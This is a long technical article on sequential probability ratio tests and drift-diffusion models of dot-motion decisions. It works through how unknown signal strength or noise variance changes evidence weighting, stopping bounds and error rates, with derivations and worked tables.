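# Sequential probability ratio tests when the signal-to-noise ratio is unknown: how to estimate reliability on a short time scale

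## What is a sequential probability ratio test, and where does the noise level enter it?

A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) chooses between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. Each observation changes a running total of evidence, and the test stops when the total favours one side strongly enough. The statistician Abraham Wald published it in the 1940s. Psychologists and neuroscientists later used it as a model of how people and animals make quick decisions about what they see.

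To turn observations into evidence, the decision-maker must know how noisy the observations are. A reading from a precise instrument should change the total a lot, and a reading from a poor one only a little. In textbook versions of the problem, the noise level is given in advance. In many real settings it is unknown and may change without warning, so the decision-maker has to estimate it quickly from the same stream of data used to make the decision. Bitzer and Kiebel proposed in 2015 that the brain does this within a few hundred milliseconds.

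### The dot-motion task

Much of the laboratory work on such decisions uses one task, in which a viewer watches a cloud of flickering dots on a screen and has to say whether it drifts left or right. Some of the dots move together in one of those directions, and the rest jump about at random. In the human experiment of *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making*, the dots filled a circular window five degrees of visual angle across. On each trial, a computer picked the share of dots that moved together, called the coherence, from a list of values from 0 to 51.2%.

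Viewers answer when they feel ready, so the experimenter records both the choice and the time it took. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, two rhesus monkeys made no errors at 51.2% coherence and answered in less than half a second on average. With weak motion they took more than a second, and on the weakest displays they did little better than chance.

Neurons in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, fire faster on average when the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction. Their firing also fluctuates from moment to moment, so a decision based on their activity at one instant would often be wrong, as Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) point out in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. The momentary evidence is what the stream delivers in one short step, before any weighting. Adding it up over many steps averages out the noise,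 but each further step takes time.

### Wald's rule

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald set out at length in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), adds up log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the logarithm of the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. It is positive when the data favour the first hypothesis and negative when they favour the second. For independent observations, the LLR of all the data is the sum of the individual LLRs. Sampling continues while this total lies between two thresholds, one above zero and one below. The test accepts the first hypothesis if the total reaches the upper threshold and the second if it reaches the lower one.

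Alan Turing's codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked in the same way during the Second World War. *Banburismus and the Brain* (Gold and Shadlen, 2002) describes how they laid pairs of German messages side by side to find out whether two Enigma machines had been in the same configuration. Letters in corresponding positions matched about one time in 13 if they had, and one time in 26 if they hadn't. Each match therefore doubled the odds of a shared configuration, each mismatch lowered them slightly, and the team stopped when the odds reached one of two "barriers".

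*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) considers a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. If the favoured side comes up 60% of the time, each head adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the total and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the test stops when one side leads by a set number of flips. To keep errors below 5%, the lead must be eight, which takes 37 flips on average. If the favoured side comes up only 55% of the time, each flip changes the total by 0.20, the lead must be 15 and the average rises to about 136 flips. The person counting has to know the size of the bias beforehand, because it determines how much evidence each flip provides and can't be seen in the flip itself.

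The thresholds determine the error rates. Every data sequence that ends at an upper threshold of height a is at least exp(a) times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so the chance of wrongly accepting the first hypothesis is at most exp(−a) times the chance of rightly accepting it. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove this inequality and add that it becomes an equality when the total lands exactly on the threshold. With discrete data, the last observation often carries the total past the threshold. For the 60% coin, a lead of seven would give 5.5% errors and a lead of eight gives 3.8%, so a test with a 5% target has to wait for a lead of eight and its error rate falls below the target.

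Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average. This holds under both hypotheses, so a test can't beat the SPRT under one hypothesis by being slower under the other. Pabbaraju and colleagues later found an elementary proof for the coin. They draw each stopping rule as a colouring of a grid of heads and tails, then turn it step by step into the SPRT's two parallel lines without raising the combined penalty for errors and flips by more than a negligible amount.

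The theorem has two conditions. Both hypotheses must be simple, meaning that each fully specifies the probability of every observation, and the observations must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. An unknown noise level violates the first condition, because "the dots drift right" no longer determines how probable a given reading is. A noise level that changes over time violates the second. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a tribute to the statistician T. L. Lai, explains that the Wald-Wolfowitz argument fails when the total is no longer a random walk with identically distributed steps. The SPRT is still nearly optimal if the average LLR per observation settles fast enough to a fixed value.

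### Gaussian evidence and the drift-diffusion model

For the dots, a convenient description of the stream is

dX = z m dt + s dW.

Here z is the correct answer, +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward. The signal strength m is the size of the mean per unit time, s² is the noise variance per unit time, and W is a Wiener process, which models pure random jitter. Over a short step of length δt, the reading x is Gaussian with mean z m δt and variance s² δt.

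The LLR of such a reading comes from dividing one Gaussian density by the other and taking the logarithm:

LLR = [(x + m δt)² − (x − m δt)²] / (2 s² δt) = 2 m x / s².

The squared terms cancel and so does the length of the step. Each reading counts in proportion to its size, with the weight 2m/s². Summing over all the steps gives

LLR = 2 m X / s²,

where X is now the plain sum of everything seen so far. Drugowitsch (2015), in *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Perceptual Decision-Making*, goes through the same derivation with m equal to 1. With known noise, X is all the observer has to remember. The order in which the readings came makes no difference.

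Shrinking δt towards zero turns the sum into a continuous path. If the dots move right, the LLR rises on average by 2m²/s² per unit time, and its variance grows by 4m²/s² per unit time. Both figures depend only on the signal-to-noise ratio k = m²/s², whose unit is one over seconds, so the total follows

dL = 2 k z dt + 2 √k dW.

This is the drift-diffusion model: a noisy total, the decision variable, drifts towards one of two bounds, and the first bound it reaches determines the choice. Bogacz and colleagues show that the SPRT converges on this model as the samples become more frequent. The path is continuous, so it cannot jump past a bound, and the inequality for the error rate becomes exact. For an error rate e, the bounds lie at plus and minus

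a = ln((1 − e)/e).

At 5% errors, a is ln 19, or 2.94.

The mean decision time follows from a balance. At the moment of stopping the total stands at a with probability 1 − e, when the choice is right, and at −a with probability e. Its mean is a(1 − 2e). It got there at an average speed of 2k, so

mean time = a(1 − 2e) / (2k) = a tanh(a/2) / (2k),

which agrees with the formula that Bogacz and colleagues give for the general model. For 5% errors the mean time is 1.32/k. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, compared this with a test whose length somebody fixes beforehand, and found that the SPRT saves 51% of the observation time at that error rate. The saving grows with the accuracy required, from 36% for very lax tests towards a limit of 75%, and is the same at every signal-to-noise ratio.

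Some rough numbers connect this to the dots. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, fitted a model of this family to the choices and reaction times of two monkeys. With the usual convention of one unit of noise variance per second, their fit for one animal puts k at about 3 per second when 12.8% of the dots move together. An error rate of 5% would then take a little under half a second of evidence. At 3.2% coherence k is sixteen times smaller, and the same accuracy would take around seven seconds. (The fitted model has two racing totals and a growing urgency to respond, so the conversion is approximate.)

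Steinemann and colleagues also recorded from up to 203 neurons at once in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in eye movements. On single trials, a weighted sum of the activity wandered much as the model predicts, with a variance that grew over time. This is good evidence that something in the brain adds up momentary evidence, but it doesn't show whether the total is of raw readings or of LLRs. The two totals are proportional as long as the noise stays the same, so they can be told apart only when it changes.

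### The weight and the stopping level

Reliability, meaning how informative the momentary evidence is, affects both the weight 2m/s² that converts a reading into evidence and the level of evidence at which to stop.

While the noise is constant, a decision-maker can adjust the bound instead of weighting the readings, because stopping when 2mX/s² reaches a is the same as stopping when the raw sum X reaches a·s²/(2m). An observer could therefore learn a suitable bound for the raw sum by trial and error, without representing the noise. Gold and Shadlen make this point about the brain. In their scheme, the evidence is the difference in firing between a neuron that prefers upward motion and one that prefers downward motion, multiplied by a constant that contains the variance. They note that a suitable decision rule can remove the need for the constant.

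The trade fails when the noise changes during a trial. For example, with m = 1, a display's noise variance might be 1 in the first second and 4 in the next. If the raw readings sum to 1 in the first second and to 0 in the second, the LLR is 2, or odds of about 7 to 1 for rightward motion. If they sum to 0 and then to 1, the LLR is 0.5 and the odds are 1.6 to 1. The raw sum is 1 in both cases, so the observer cannot distinguish them by setting a bound on it and has to weight each reading according to the noise level when it arrived.

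Reliability also affects the stopping level for a reason that has nothing to do with units. So far the error rate has been a given, but a viewer who faces seven seconds of staring for 95% accuracy may prefer to guess sooner. Drugowitsch treats the case in which a correct choice earns a reward of 1 and every unit of time costs c. When the observer knows the reliability, the best policy still has two constant bounds. Maximising the reward minus the cost of time, with the formulas above, puts them where

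a + sinh a = k/c.

The right-hand side shrinks as the noise grows. Suppose k/c is 12.4 at a certain noise level, which makes an error rate of 5% optimal. If the noise variance then quadruples, the best bound falls from 2.94 to about 1.34, and the observer should accept 21% errors. Noisier evidence calls for a smaller weight on each reading and also a lower standard of certainty, because each extra second of waiting provides less information.

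### What a wrong noise estimate costs

Suppose the observer aims at 5% errors but assumes a noise variance r times the true one. The computed LLR is then the true LLR divided by r. The observer stops when the computed LLR reaches 2.94, when the true LLR is 2.94r, so the formulas for error rate and mean time apply with 2.94r in place of a. The last column of the table gives the net reward in the example above, where 2.94 is the best bound if the assumed variance is correct.

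| Assumed variance divided by true variance | True LLR at stopping | Error rate | Mean time, relative to the correct test | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.74 | 32% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1.47 | 19% | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 5% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5.89 | 0.3% | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 11.8 | about 1 in 130,000 | 4.4 | 0.53 |

An observer who underestimates the noise mistakes random fluctuations for evidence, deciding in about a tenth of the time they would take if they knew the true noise level and getting nearly a third of the choices wrong. Overestimating the noise almost eliminates errors but more than quadruples the decision time. With the reward and time penalty used here, overestimating is the worse mistake, since its net reward of 0.53 is barely higher than the 0.50 from guessing immediately.

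However, the net reward is almost flat near the best bound, so a variance estimate that is off by a quarter in either direction reduces the net reward by only about 0.01. A decision-maker who has to estimate the noise quickly can therefore use a rough estimate, which affects how short the estimation can be.

In all five rows the procedure is still an SPRT. No test could reach its actual error rate faster, and the whole loss comes from stopping at the wrong level. If the noise differs from trial to trial while the observer keeps one assumed value, the observer decides faster on noisier trials. Suppose k is 1 per second at the assumed noise. On a trial with four times that variance, the raw sum swings widely and hits a bound after 0.52 seconds on average, although a 5% error rate would require 5.3 seconds. On a trial with a quarter of the assumed variance, the sum climbs steadily and takes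 1.47 seconds, although 0.33 seconds would be enough for the same error rate.

### Unknown strength and unknown noise

A low signal-to-noise ratio can come from a weak signal or from strong noise, and the formulas for error rate and mean time do not distinguish between them. Modellers often make use of this. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, by Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick, fixes the drift at one unit and varies difficulty only through the noise. This is harmless if the observer knows both the drift and the noise, but the distinction matters a great deal if the observer has to estimate them. Halving m and quadrupling s² both divide k by four, but halving m halves the proper weight 2m/s², while quadrupling s² cuts it to a quarter.

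The case where the signal strength is unknown has been studied more. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, note that much of the theory assumes, perhaps implicitly, that the decision-maker knows how difficult the trial is. An SPRT designed for one signal strength can do badly at another. If none of the dots move together, the total has no drift and takes a²/(4k) on average to reach a bound, where k is the ratio the test was designed for. For a nominal error rate of 0.1%, this is 11.9/k, longer than the 9.5/k a fixed-length test would need. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, address this weakness by looking for the test that makes the fewest errors while keeping its expected length under a cap for every possible source of data. Unless the test is allowed to stop at random, the answer is a fixed-length test, so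 protecting against every source gives up all the time the SPRT saved.

A milder remedy is available when only the strength is uncertain. As long as m and s² stay constant within a trial, every reading deserves the same weight, and the sign of the raw sum still indicates the more likely answer. The observer only has to reconsider when to stop, which leads to bounds that change with time. When the noise level fluctuates and is uncertain, the observer also has to reconsider how much weight each reading deserves relative to the others.

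The two unknowns also affect the data differently. The strength m affects only the drift of the total, and so does the direction. After a time t, the standard error of an estimate of m is s/√t. At the average stopping time of a test with 5% errors, this standard error is still 87% of m, so an observer who waited for a good estimate of the strength would have known the direction long before getting one. The noise variance determines how far successive readings scatter around their mean, and that scatter is the same whichever way the dots are moving. An observer can therefore begin to measure it from the first few readings, before having any idea of the direction.

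## What should the test do when the strength of the signal is unknown?

In most dot-motion experiments, the coherence changes from trial to trial and the viewer isn't told what it is. Suppose the noise variance is known and fixed at 1 per second, while the signal strength m varies between trials. The signal-to-noise ratio k is then m². The viewer only has to name the direction, but the signal strength affects how confident they should be in a given total and how long they should look.

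### Belief from the total and the clock

Drugowitsch combines the direction and the strength in one number, the signed mean μ = z m, which is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward. Before the trial, the observer's belief about μ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. This prior makes weak signals more common than strong ones. With v = 4 per second, k averages 4 per second but is below 1 on 38% of trials.

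Each reading over a short step δt has mean μ δt and variance δt. Multiplying the densities of all the readings up to time t, and dropping every factor that doesn't contain μ, leaves

exp(μX − μ²t/2),

where X is again the plain sum of the readings. The prior contributes a factor exp(−μ²/(2v)), so the posterior is proportional to

exp(μX − (1/v + t) μ²/2).

This is a Gaussian with mean X/(1/v + t) and variance 1/(1/v + t). The prior has the same effect as 1/v seconds of earlier viewing in which the total came out at zero, which is a quarter of a second if v = 4. The belief g that the dots move right is the share of this Gaussian above zero:

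g = Φ(X / √(1/v + t)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

When the strength is known, the belief is 1/(1 + exp(−2mX)), which does not include the time t. The term μ²t/2 is the same for +m and −m, so it cancels when the observer compares the two directions. It no longer cancels when several strengths are possible. The factor exp(−m²t/2) shrinks fastest for strong signals, which would have moved the total far from zero by now. If the total is still small after a long time, the signal is probably weak, and a small total from a weak signal could easily be due to chance. The observer therefore has to track both X and t, using the elapsed time as a rough measure of difficulty.

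With v = 4, a total of 1 gives a belief of 92% after a quarter of a second, but only 84% after three quarters of a second and 75% after two seconds.

Malhotra and colleagues study a discrete version, in which each observation is an "up" or a "down". In one of their mixtures, half the trials are informative, with each observation favouring the correct side with probability 0.7, and the other half are coin flips. The same lead is then weaker evidence after more observations. By Bayes' rule, a lead of four after four observations means that the trial is informative with probability 67% and the leading side is correct with probability 81%. If the lead is still four after 20 observations, these probabilities are 33% and 65%, and after 40 observations they are 8% and 54%.

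The path the total took to its present value does not affect the belief. Neither does the fact that the observer has not yet stopped, even though a strong signal would often have triggered a decision already. The ratio of a path's probabilities under any two strengths is the same for every path that ends at the same X at the same time t, so removing the paths that hit a bound earlier leaves the comparison between strengths unchanged. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues prove this for bounds of any shape in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (2012), so they can calculate the belief first and then look for the best bounds.

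### Why the bound on belief falls

As before, a correct choice earns a reward of 1 and each unit of time costs c. At every moment the observer can choose right, choose left or look a little longer. Let V(g, t) be the reward that an observer with belief g at time t can expect from then on, minus the cost of any further time. Bellman's equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming, sets V equal to the best of the three options:

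V(g, t) = max{ g, 1 − g, E[V(g′, t + δt)] − c δt }.

The expected reward is g for choosing right and 1 − g for choosing left. Looking for a further δt reduces the reward by c δt and leads to a new belief g′, which the observer can't predict but whose probabilities follow from the posterior. The observer should keep looking when doing so has the highest expected reward. The beliefs at which this stops being the best option form two bounds, symmetric about one half.

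No general formula for these bounds exists, so Drugowitsch and colleagues compute them by working backwards in time. They assume that the observer must decide by a very late deadline, about five times the longest decision time of interest. At the deadline, V is the larger of g and 1 − g. They then use the equation to find V one time step earlier, and repeat this until they reach the start of the trial. They divide the belief into 500 levels and time into steps of 5 milliseconds.

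The bounds move towards a half as the trial goes on. To see why, consider what the observer gains by waiting. On average the belief an instant from now equals the belief now, because an observer who expected it to rise would already have raised it. Waiting is useful only because the belief will move one way or the other and may end up far enough from a half to make the choice safer, or on the other side of a half and so reverse the choice. Over a short step, the variance of this movement is

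φ(Φ⁻¹(g))² δt / (1/v + t),

where φ is the standard normal density. The numerator depends only on the current belief, while the denominator grows with time. With v = 4, an observer who is 80% sure after three quarters of a second will see the belief move with a quarter of the variance that the same 80% would have had at the outset. After 3.75 seconds it is a sixteenth. A second of waiting costs as much as ever, so at some point a level of belief that used to justify further looking no longer does.

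When the strength is known, the corresponding variance is 4m²g²(1 − g)² δt. This doesn't depend on t, so an observer who is 80% sure is in the same position whenever they reach that level of certainty. The best bounds in Wald's problem are therefore flat.

### Chernoff's problem

Statisticians studied this question long before psychologists did. In 1961 Herman Chernoff asked how best to test the sign of a drift that has a normal prior, when each unit of time carries a constant penalty and a wrong answer carries a penalty proportional to the size of the drift. Penalizing errors this way suits a choice between two medical treatments, where picking the worse one does little harm if they are nearly equal.

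*Sequential Tests and the Heat Equation* credits Chernoff with showing that the heat equation, which describes how warmth spreads through a solid, is the natural tool for approximating such tests. The stopping bounds are the edges of the region in which the equation holds. Because their position must also be found, this is called a free-boundary problem. Breakwell and Chernoff (1964) solved it for the late part of the test in *Sequential Tests for the Mean of a Normal Distribution II (Large t)*, and Chernoff (1965) solved it for the early part in *Sequential Test for the Mean of a Normal Distribution III (Small t)*. Both papers compared the Bayesian test with the best sequential likelihood ratio test. According to Muravlev and Zhitlukhin (2018), in *A Bayesian sequential test for the drift of a fractional Brownian motion*, an exact solution for the times in between came only decades later.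 They extend it to noise that is correlated over time, and point out that the best bounds on the accumulated total in Chernoff's problem don't move in only one direction.

In a dot-motion task, the penalty for an error is the same on easy and hard trials. John Bather considered this penalty in 1962, again with a normal prior. Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2018), in *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion*, allow any prior and prove that, at a given level of belief, the belief never moves faster as time passes. It strictly slows down for every prior except one that allows only two values of μ, which is Wald's case. The bounds on belief therefore never widen.

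They admit that this result is hard to see intuitively, because two effects compete. An observer who stays undecided comes to think that μ is close to zero, where a small change in the data could change which sign seems more likely. This should make the belief more volatile. But possible values of μ that lie close together are also hard to tell apart, so the observer attributes most changes in the total to noise. Their proof shows that the second effect is always stronger.

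Ekström and Vaicenavicius also show that if the prior leaves a gap around zero, the bounds eventually approach those of a test in which only the two values at the edges of the gap are possible. For a symmetric prior, the weakest signal in the mixture therefore determines how sure an observer who has waited a long time should be before stopping. In the earlier example, dividing k by four lowered the right stopping level from 95% to 79%. If an experimenter mixes two signals that differ by this much, the best bound starts somewhere below 95% and falls towards 79%.

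If the possible strengths reach down to zero on both sides, as they do with a Gaussian prior, the bounds fall to a half, and an observer who has waited long enough should guess. The same is true of experiments that include displays with 0% coherence, where the computer picks the rewarded side at random. Drugowitsch and colleagues treat these trials as having extremely weak motion, with half the trials in each direction.

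### Belief and total can move differently

A falling bound on belief doesn't imply a falling bound on the total. Solving the formula for the belief for X gives

X = √(1/v + t) Φ⁻¹(g).

To hold the belief at 80% with v = 4, the bound on the total would have to double in the first 0.75 seconds and double again by 3.75 seconds. The observer requires less certainty as time passes, but needs a larger total to reach any given level of certainty. The shape of the bound on X depends on which of these changes faster.

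Malhotra and colleagues calculated this shape for a range of mixtures. Their decision-maker maximises rewards per unit time, with no separate penalty for each observation, and each trial is followed by a delay 150 times as long as the interval between observations. If the observations in every trial favour the correct side with probability 0.7, the best rule is to stop at a lead of five. If half the trials are coin flips instead, the best rule is to stop at a lead of four early on and at progressively smaller leads later, until at the 44th observation the decision-maker should guess even without a lead. But if the probability in the harder half is 0.6, the required lead stays at five for at least the first 50 observations.

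When very easy trials (0.95) are mixed with moderately hard ones (0.6), the required lead increases from four to six over the course of a trial. A small lead is enough on a very easy trial because each observation carries so much information. The longer a trial goes without a decision, the more likely it is to be a hard one, which requires a larger lead. The probability of being correct at the bound still falls throughout, consistent with the general result of Ekström and Vaicenavicius.

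Fits to behaviour usually compare a flat bound on the total with a falling one, but a good fit for the flat bound doesn't show that people ignore the time. Malhotra and colleagues computed the best bounds for nine published experimental designs, most with a wide range of difficulties, and found them nearly flat. Even a perfect decision-maker would therefore have behaved much like one with a fixed bound in these experiments. The calculation is approximate, because nobody knows exactly how much evidence a viewer gets from, say, 12.8% coherence, but the slopes changed little when the researchers varied the delay between trials.

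### What the 2012 study inferred from behaviour

Drugowitsch and colleagues worked backwards from the observed choices to infer how much the observer loses by taking longer to decide. They used 6,149 trials from two monkeys and about 560 from each of six people, all on the dot-motion task with coherences from 0 to 51.2%.

If an observer follows the theory, their belief at the moment of decision equals the fraction of correct choices among all decisions made at that time, pooled over coherences. An experimenter can therefore recover the bound on belief using only the accuracy at each decision time. The cost is then the only unknown left in Bellman's equation at each time, and the experimenter can solve for it because stopping and continuing must be equally good at the bound.

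Since the observer doesn't know the coherence, the bound at any given time must be the same on every trial. Accuracy at the bound still differs between coherences. If the total stops at height θ, the chance of a correct choice on trials of strength m is 1/(1 + exp(−2mθ)), which only the experimenter can calculate. By the same reasoning, any urgency signal in the brain (extra activity that pushes the observer towards a decision as time passes) should grow at the same rate whatever the coherence. Recordings from the monkeys' lateral intraparietal area agreed with this.

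A model with a bound that could change over time fitted all eight subjects better than one with a constant bound. The inferred penalty per unit time was roughly constant at first and then rose steeply, in both monkeys and people. Neither a zero penalty nor a constant one could reproduce the behaviour. Uncertainty about signal strength therefore does not fully explain how far the subjects lowered their bounds. The calculation by Malhotra and colleagues also suggests this, because they found a nearly flat optimal bound for nine designs, including the experiment that supplied the human data.

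It is less clear what the rising cost shows. It is a real cost only if the subjects were behaving optimally. Otherwise it only describes how much earlier they stopped than the theory recommends. The six people earned the same money however well they did, so they had no financial reason to maximise their rate of correct answers. Assuming different penalties for errors did not change the conclusions qualitatively. Other researchers have also reached different conclusions about the bounds. Malhotra and colleagues recount that a comparison across eight studies favoured fixed bounds overall in humans, as did five out of six experiments in another comparison. But in their own experiments, which controlled both the evidence and the rewards, people adjusted the slope of their bounds in the direction the theory predicts.

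### How fast an observer can learn the strength

An apparently simpler plan would be to measure m first and then run Wald's test with the right settings. The plan fails because m is so slow to measure. The natural estimate of μ after time t is X/t, whose standard error is 1/√t. Relative to the strength itself, the error is

1/(m√t) = 1/√(kt).

When the noise is known, X contains all the information in the readings about μ, so no other way of using them can improve on this. Dividing the same stretch of time into finer steps doesn't help either.

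If k = 4 per second and the strength is known, a test with a 5% error rate stops after about 330 milliseconds on average. The relative error in the estimate of m is then 87%, so the observer can barely distinguish the actual strength from one nearly twice as large or from almost nothing. Reducing that error to 25% requires kt = 16, which takes 4 seconds, twelve times as long as the decision the estimate was meant to help with. By then the sign of the total would be wrong only about once in 30,000 trials.

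This comparison does not depend on k, because a weaker signal slows the decision and the measurement by the same factor. Direction and strength come from the same estimate of μ, and μ lies √(kt) standard errors from zero. One or two standard errors are enough for a good guess at the sign of μ, but a precise estimate of its size requires many more.

Prior knowledge helps only a little. With v = 4, the observer starts with a standard deviation of 2 for μ, and after 330 milliseconds it is still 1.3. Information from other trials can help more if the strength stays the same. In a block of trials at constant coherence, with feedback about the right answers, about a dozen decisions would supply the 4 seconds of evidence. If the coherence changes on every trial, the observer can learn only the range of strengths to expect from other trials.

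The Bayesian observer of the earlier sections computes its belief by averaging over all the strengths that are still plausible, and the larger ones gradually become implausible as time passes. The observer can act on this belief before it has a meaningful estimate of m.

### A fixed bound on the raw total

A cruder rule is to add up the unweighted readings and stop when the total reaches +θ or −θ, with the same θ on every trial. The observer doesn't need to know m or keep track of time, because equal weights are right whatever the signal strength. The observer does need a sensible θ, which depends on the usual mix of difficulties and on how much delay matters, but can find it by trial and error over many decisions.

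At strength m, the rule gives the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2mθ)) and takes a mean time of θ tanh(mθ)/m. When there is no signal, the mean time is θ². The following table shows the results for an equal mixture of five signal-to-noise ratios, with θ set to 0.5, close to the best fixed bound for this mixture. Each second spent deciding reduces the reward by 0.32. With this penalty, a 5% error rate is best when k is 4 per second. The last column shows the reward an observer would get by learning the strength at the start of each trial and setting the bound accordingly.

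| k (per second) | Correct choices | Mean time (seconds) | Net reward, fixed bound | Net reward, strength known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

An observer using the fixed bound earns 0.676 per trial on average, compared with 0.700 for the informed observer. The best policy for an observer who isn't told the strength must earn between these two amounts, so using a fixed bound here loses at most 0.024 per trial. Guessing immediately would earn 0.5, so the fixed bound achieves at least 88% of the possible gain from looking at the evidence first.

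It does this well because the same total corresponds to less certainty the longer it takes to reach. For an observer with the Gaussian prior and v = 4, a total of 0.5 means a belief of 76% after a quarter of a second, 69% after three quarters of a second and 63% after two seconds. The rule therefore requires less certainty for slower decisions, as the optimal policy does, without referring to time.

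Two thirds of the shortfall comes from trials with no signal, where the informed observer guesses at once but the fixed bound delays the guess by a quarter of a second. The optimal policy can recover only part of this loss, because detecting that the signal is absent takes time. A bound on the total that falls over time would be more valuable if more trials had no signal or if long waits carried a larger penalty.

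## What should the test do when the noise level is constant but unknown?

Suppose the viewer knows the signal strength m but not the noise variance s², which differs between trials but stays constant within each one. The viewer receives one reading per unit of time. Each reading is an independent draw from a Gaussian with variance s² and mean +m if the dots move right or −m if they move left.

If the observer knew s², the LLR would be 2mX/s², where X is the sum of the readings. Without s², the observer can tell from the sign of X which direction is more likely, but not how strongly X favours it.

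### Averaging over the variance

A Bayesian observer considers every possible variance v and weights it by its plausibility. A convenient prior is the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

v^(−a−1) exp(−b/v).

Here a and b are parameters of the prior, and a no longer means the height of a bound. The prior has the same effect as 2a earlier readings whose squared deviations from their mean added up to 2b.

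If the dots move right and the variance is v, the probability density of n readings is proportional to v^(−n/2) exp(−Σ(x − m)²/(2v)). Multiplying this by the prior and integrating over v gives a constant divided by

[b + ½Σ(x − m)²]^(a + n/2).

Leftward motion gives the same expression with x + m in place of x − m, and the same constant. If both directions were equally likely beforehand, the odds for rightward motion are therefore

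odds = [(b + ½Σ(x + m)²) / (b + ½Σ(x − m)²)]^(a + n/2).

The fraction compares how far the readings lie from −m with how far they lie from +m. It no longer contains the variance, and the observer needs only the number of readings, their sum and the sum of their squares to calculate the odds.

Suppose m = 1, a = b = 1 and the readings are 2, −1, 3, 0.5 and 1.5. The squared distances from −1 add up to 33.5 and those from +1 to 9.5. An observer who doesn't know the variance gets odds of (17.75/5.75)^3.5, or about 52 to 1. One who knows that it is 4 gets an LLR of 2 × 6/4 = 3, or odds of 20 to 1. The table shows both observers' results after each reading. Its last column gives the variance that would produce the first observer's odds in the ordinary formula.

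| Reading | Sum so far | Odds, variance unknown | Odds, variance known to be 4 | Equivalent variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 52 | 20 | 3.0 |

The first observer is more confident because this prior assigns only a 22% probability to a variance above 4, and the readings don't scatter enough to make such a high variance likely.

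The equivalent variance keeps changing, and each change alters the weight of every reading so far. The observer therefore can't convert each reading into evidence only once. It is simpler to keep the raw sum of the readings and multiply it by the current weight when computing the odds.

As a result, a more extreme reading can lower the odds even though it raises the sum. If the third reading had been 10 instead of 3, the sum would have been 13 instead of 6. An observer who knew the variance was 4 would then have had odds of 665 to 1. For an observer who didn't know the variance, the odds would have fallen from 52 to about 5, because a reading of 10 is strong evidence that the noise is large, which makes the other readings weaker evidence.

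### Weak signals

The two sums of squares differ only in the sign of one term, so the logarithm of the odds is

(a + n/2) ln[(C + mX)/(C − mX)], with C = b + ½Σ(x² + m²).

When the signal is weak compared with the noise, mX is small compared with C and the logarithm is close to 2mX/C. The expression then becomes the ordinary LLR,

LLR ≈ 2mX/ŝ², with ŝ² = (2b + Σx² + nm²)/(2a + n).

When the signal is weak, the term nm² hardly matters, and ŝ² is roughly the mean squared reading, adjusted slightly by the prior. The observer can then estimate the variance and use it in Wald's formula. In the example the signal isn't weak, and the approximation gives 36 to 1 instead of 52 to 1. For one of the monkeys described earlier, k was about 3 per second at 12.8% coherence. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, the approximation would typically be off by about a tenth of a percent after many readings.

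Evidence also grows more slowly when the variance is unknown. If the dots move right, the average squared distance of the readings from +m settles at s² and the distance from −m at s² + 4m². In the long run the logarithm of the odds grows by

½ ln(1 + 4m²/s²)

per reading, compared with 2m²/s² for an observer who knows the variance. The difference arises because someone who believes that the dots move left can partly explain the readings by assuming more noise. At k = 3 per second, this slows the growth by 6% if readings come every 10 milliseconds and by 18% if they come every 40.

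### Does the observer need the variance at all?

An observer who only wants to maximise reward loses a modest amount by ignoring the noise level, provided it stays constant within each trial. Suppose m is 1 per second and the noise variance per second is 1/16, 1/4, 1 or 4, each equally often. Each second reduces the reward by 0.32, as before. The best fixed bound on the raw sum is then about 0.36, which earns an average of 0.724 per trial. An observer who knew the variance at the start of every trial would earn 0.751, and one who guessed immediately would earn 0.5. The fixed bound therefore achieves 89% of the improvement over guessing that knowing the variance would allow.

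However, its accuracy is very uneven, with almost no errors at the lowest noise level and 46% errors at the highest. To keep errors below 5% at every noise level, the observer must either set the fixed bound on the raw sum for the worst case, which makes all the other trials needlessly slow, or judge the noise from the readings.

### What statisticians do instead

GlobalSpec's *Sequential Statistics* explains that in 1947 Wald proposed averaging over a prior, which he called a "weight function", when a hypothesis leaves a parameter unspecified. Each hypothesis then gives a single average probability for any set of readings, and Wald's thresholds apply to the ratio of the two averages. These thresholds keep the error rate below its target on average over the weight function, but the rate can exceed the target at a particular noise level, especially one with little weight.

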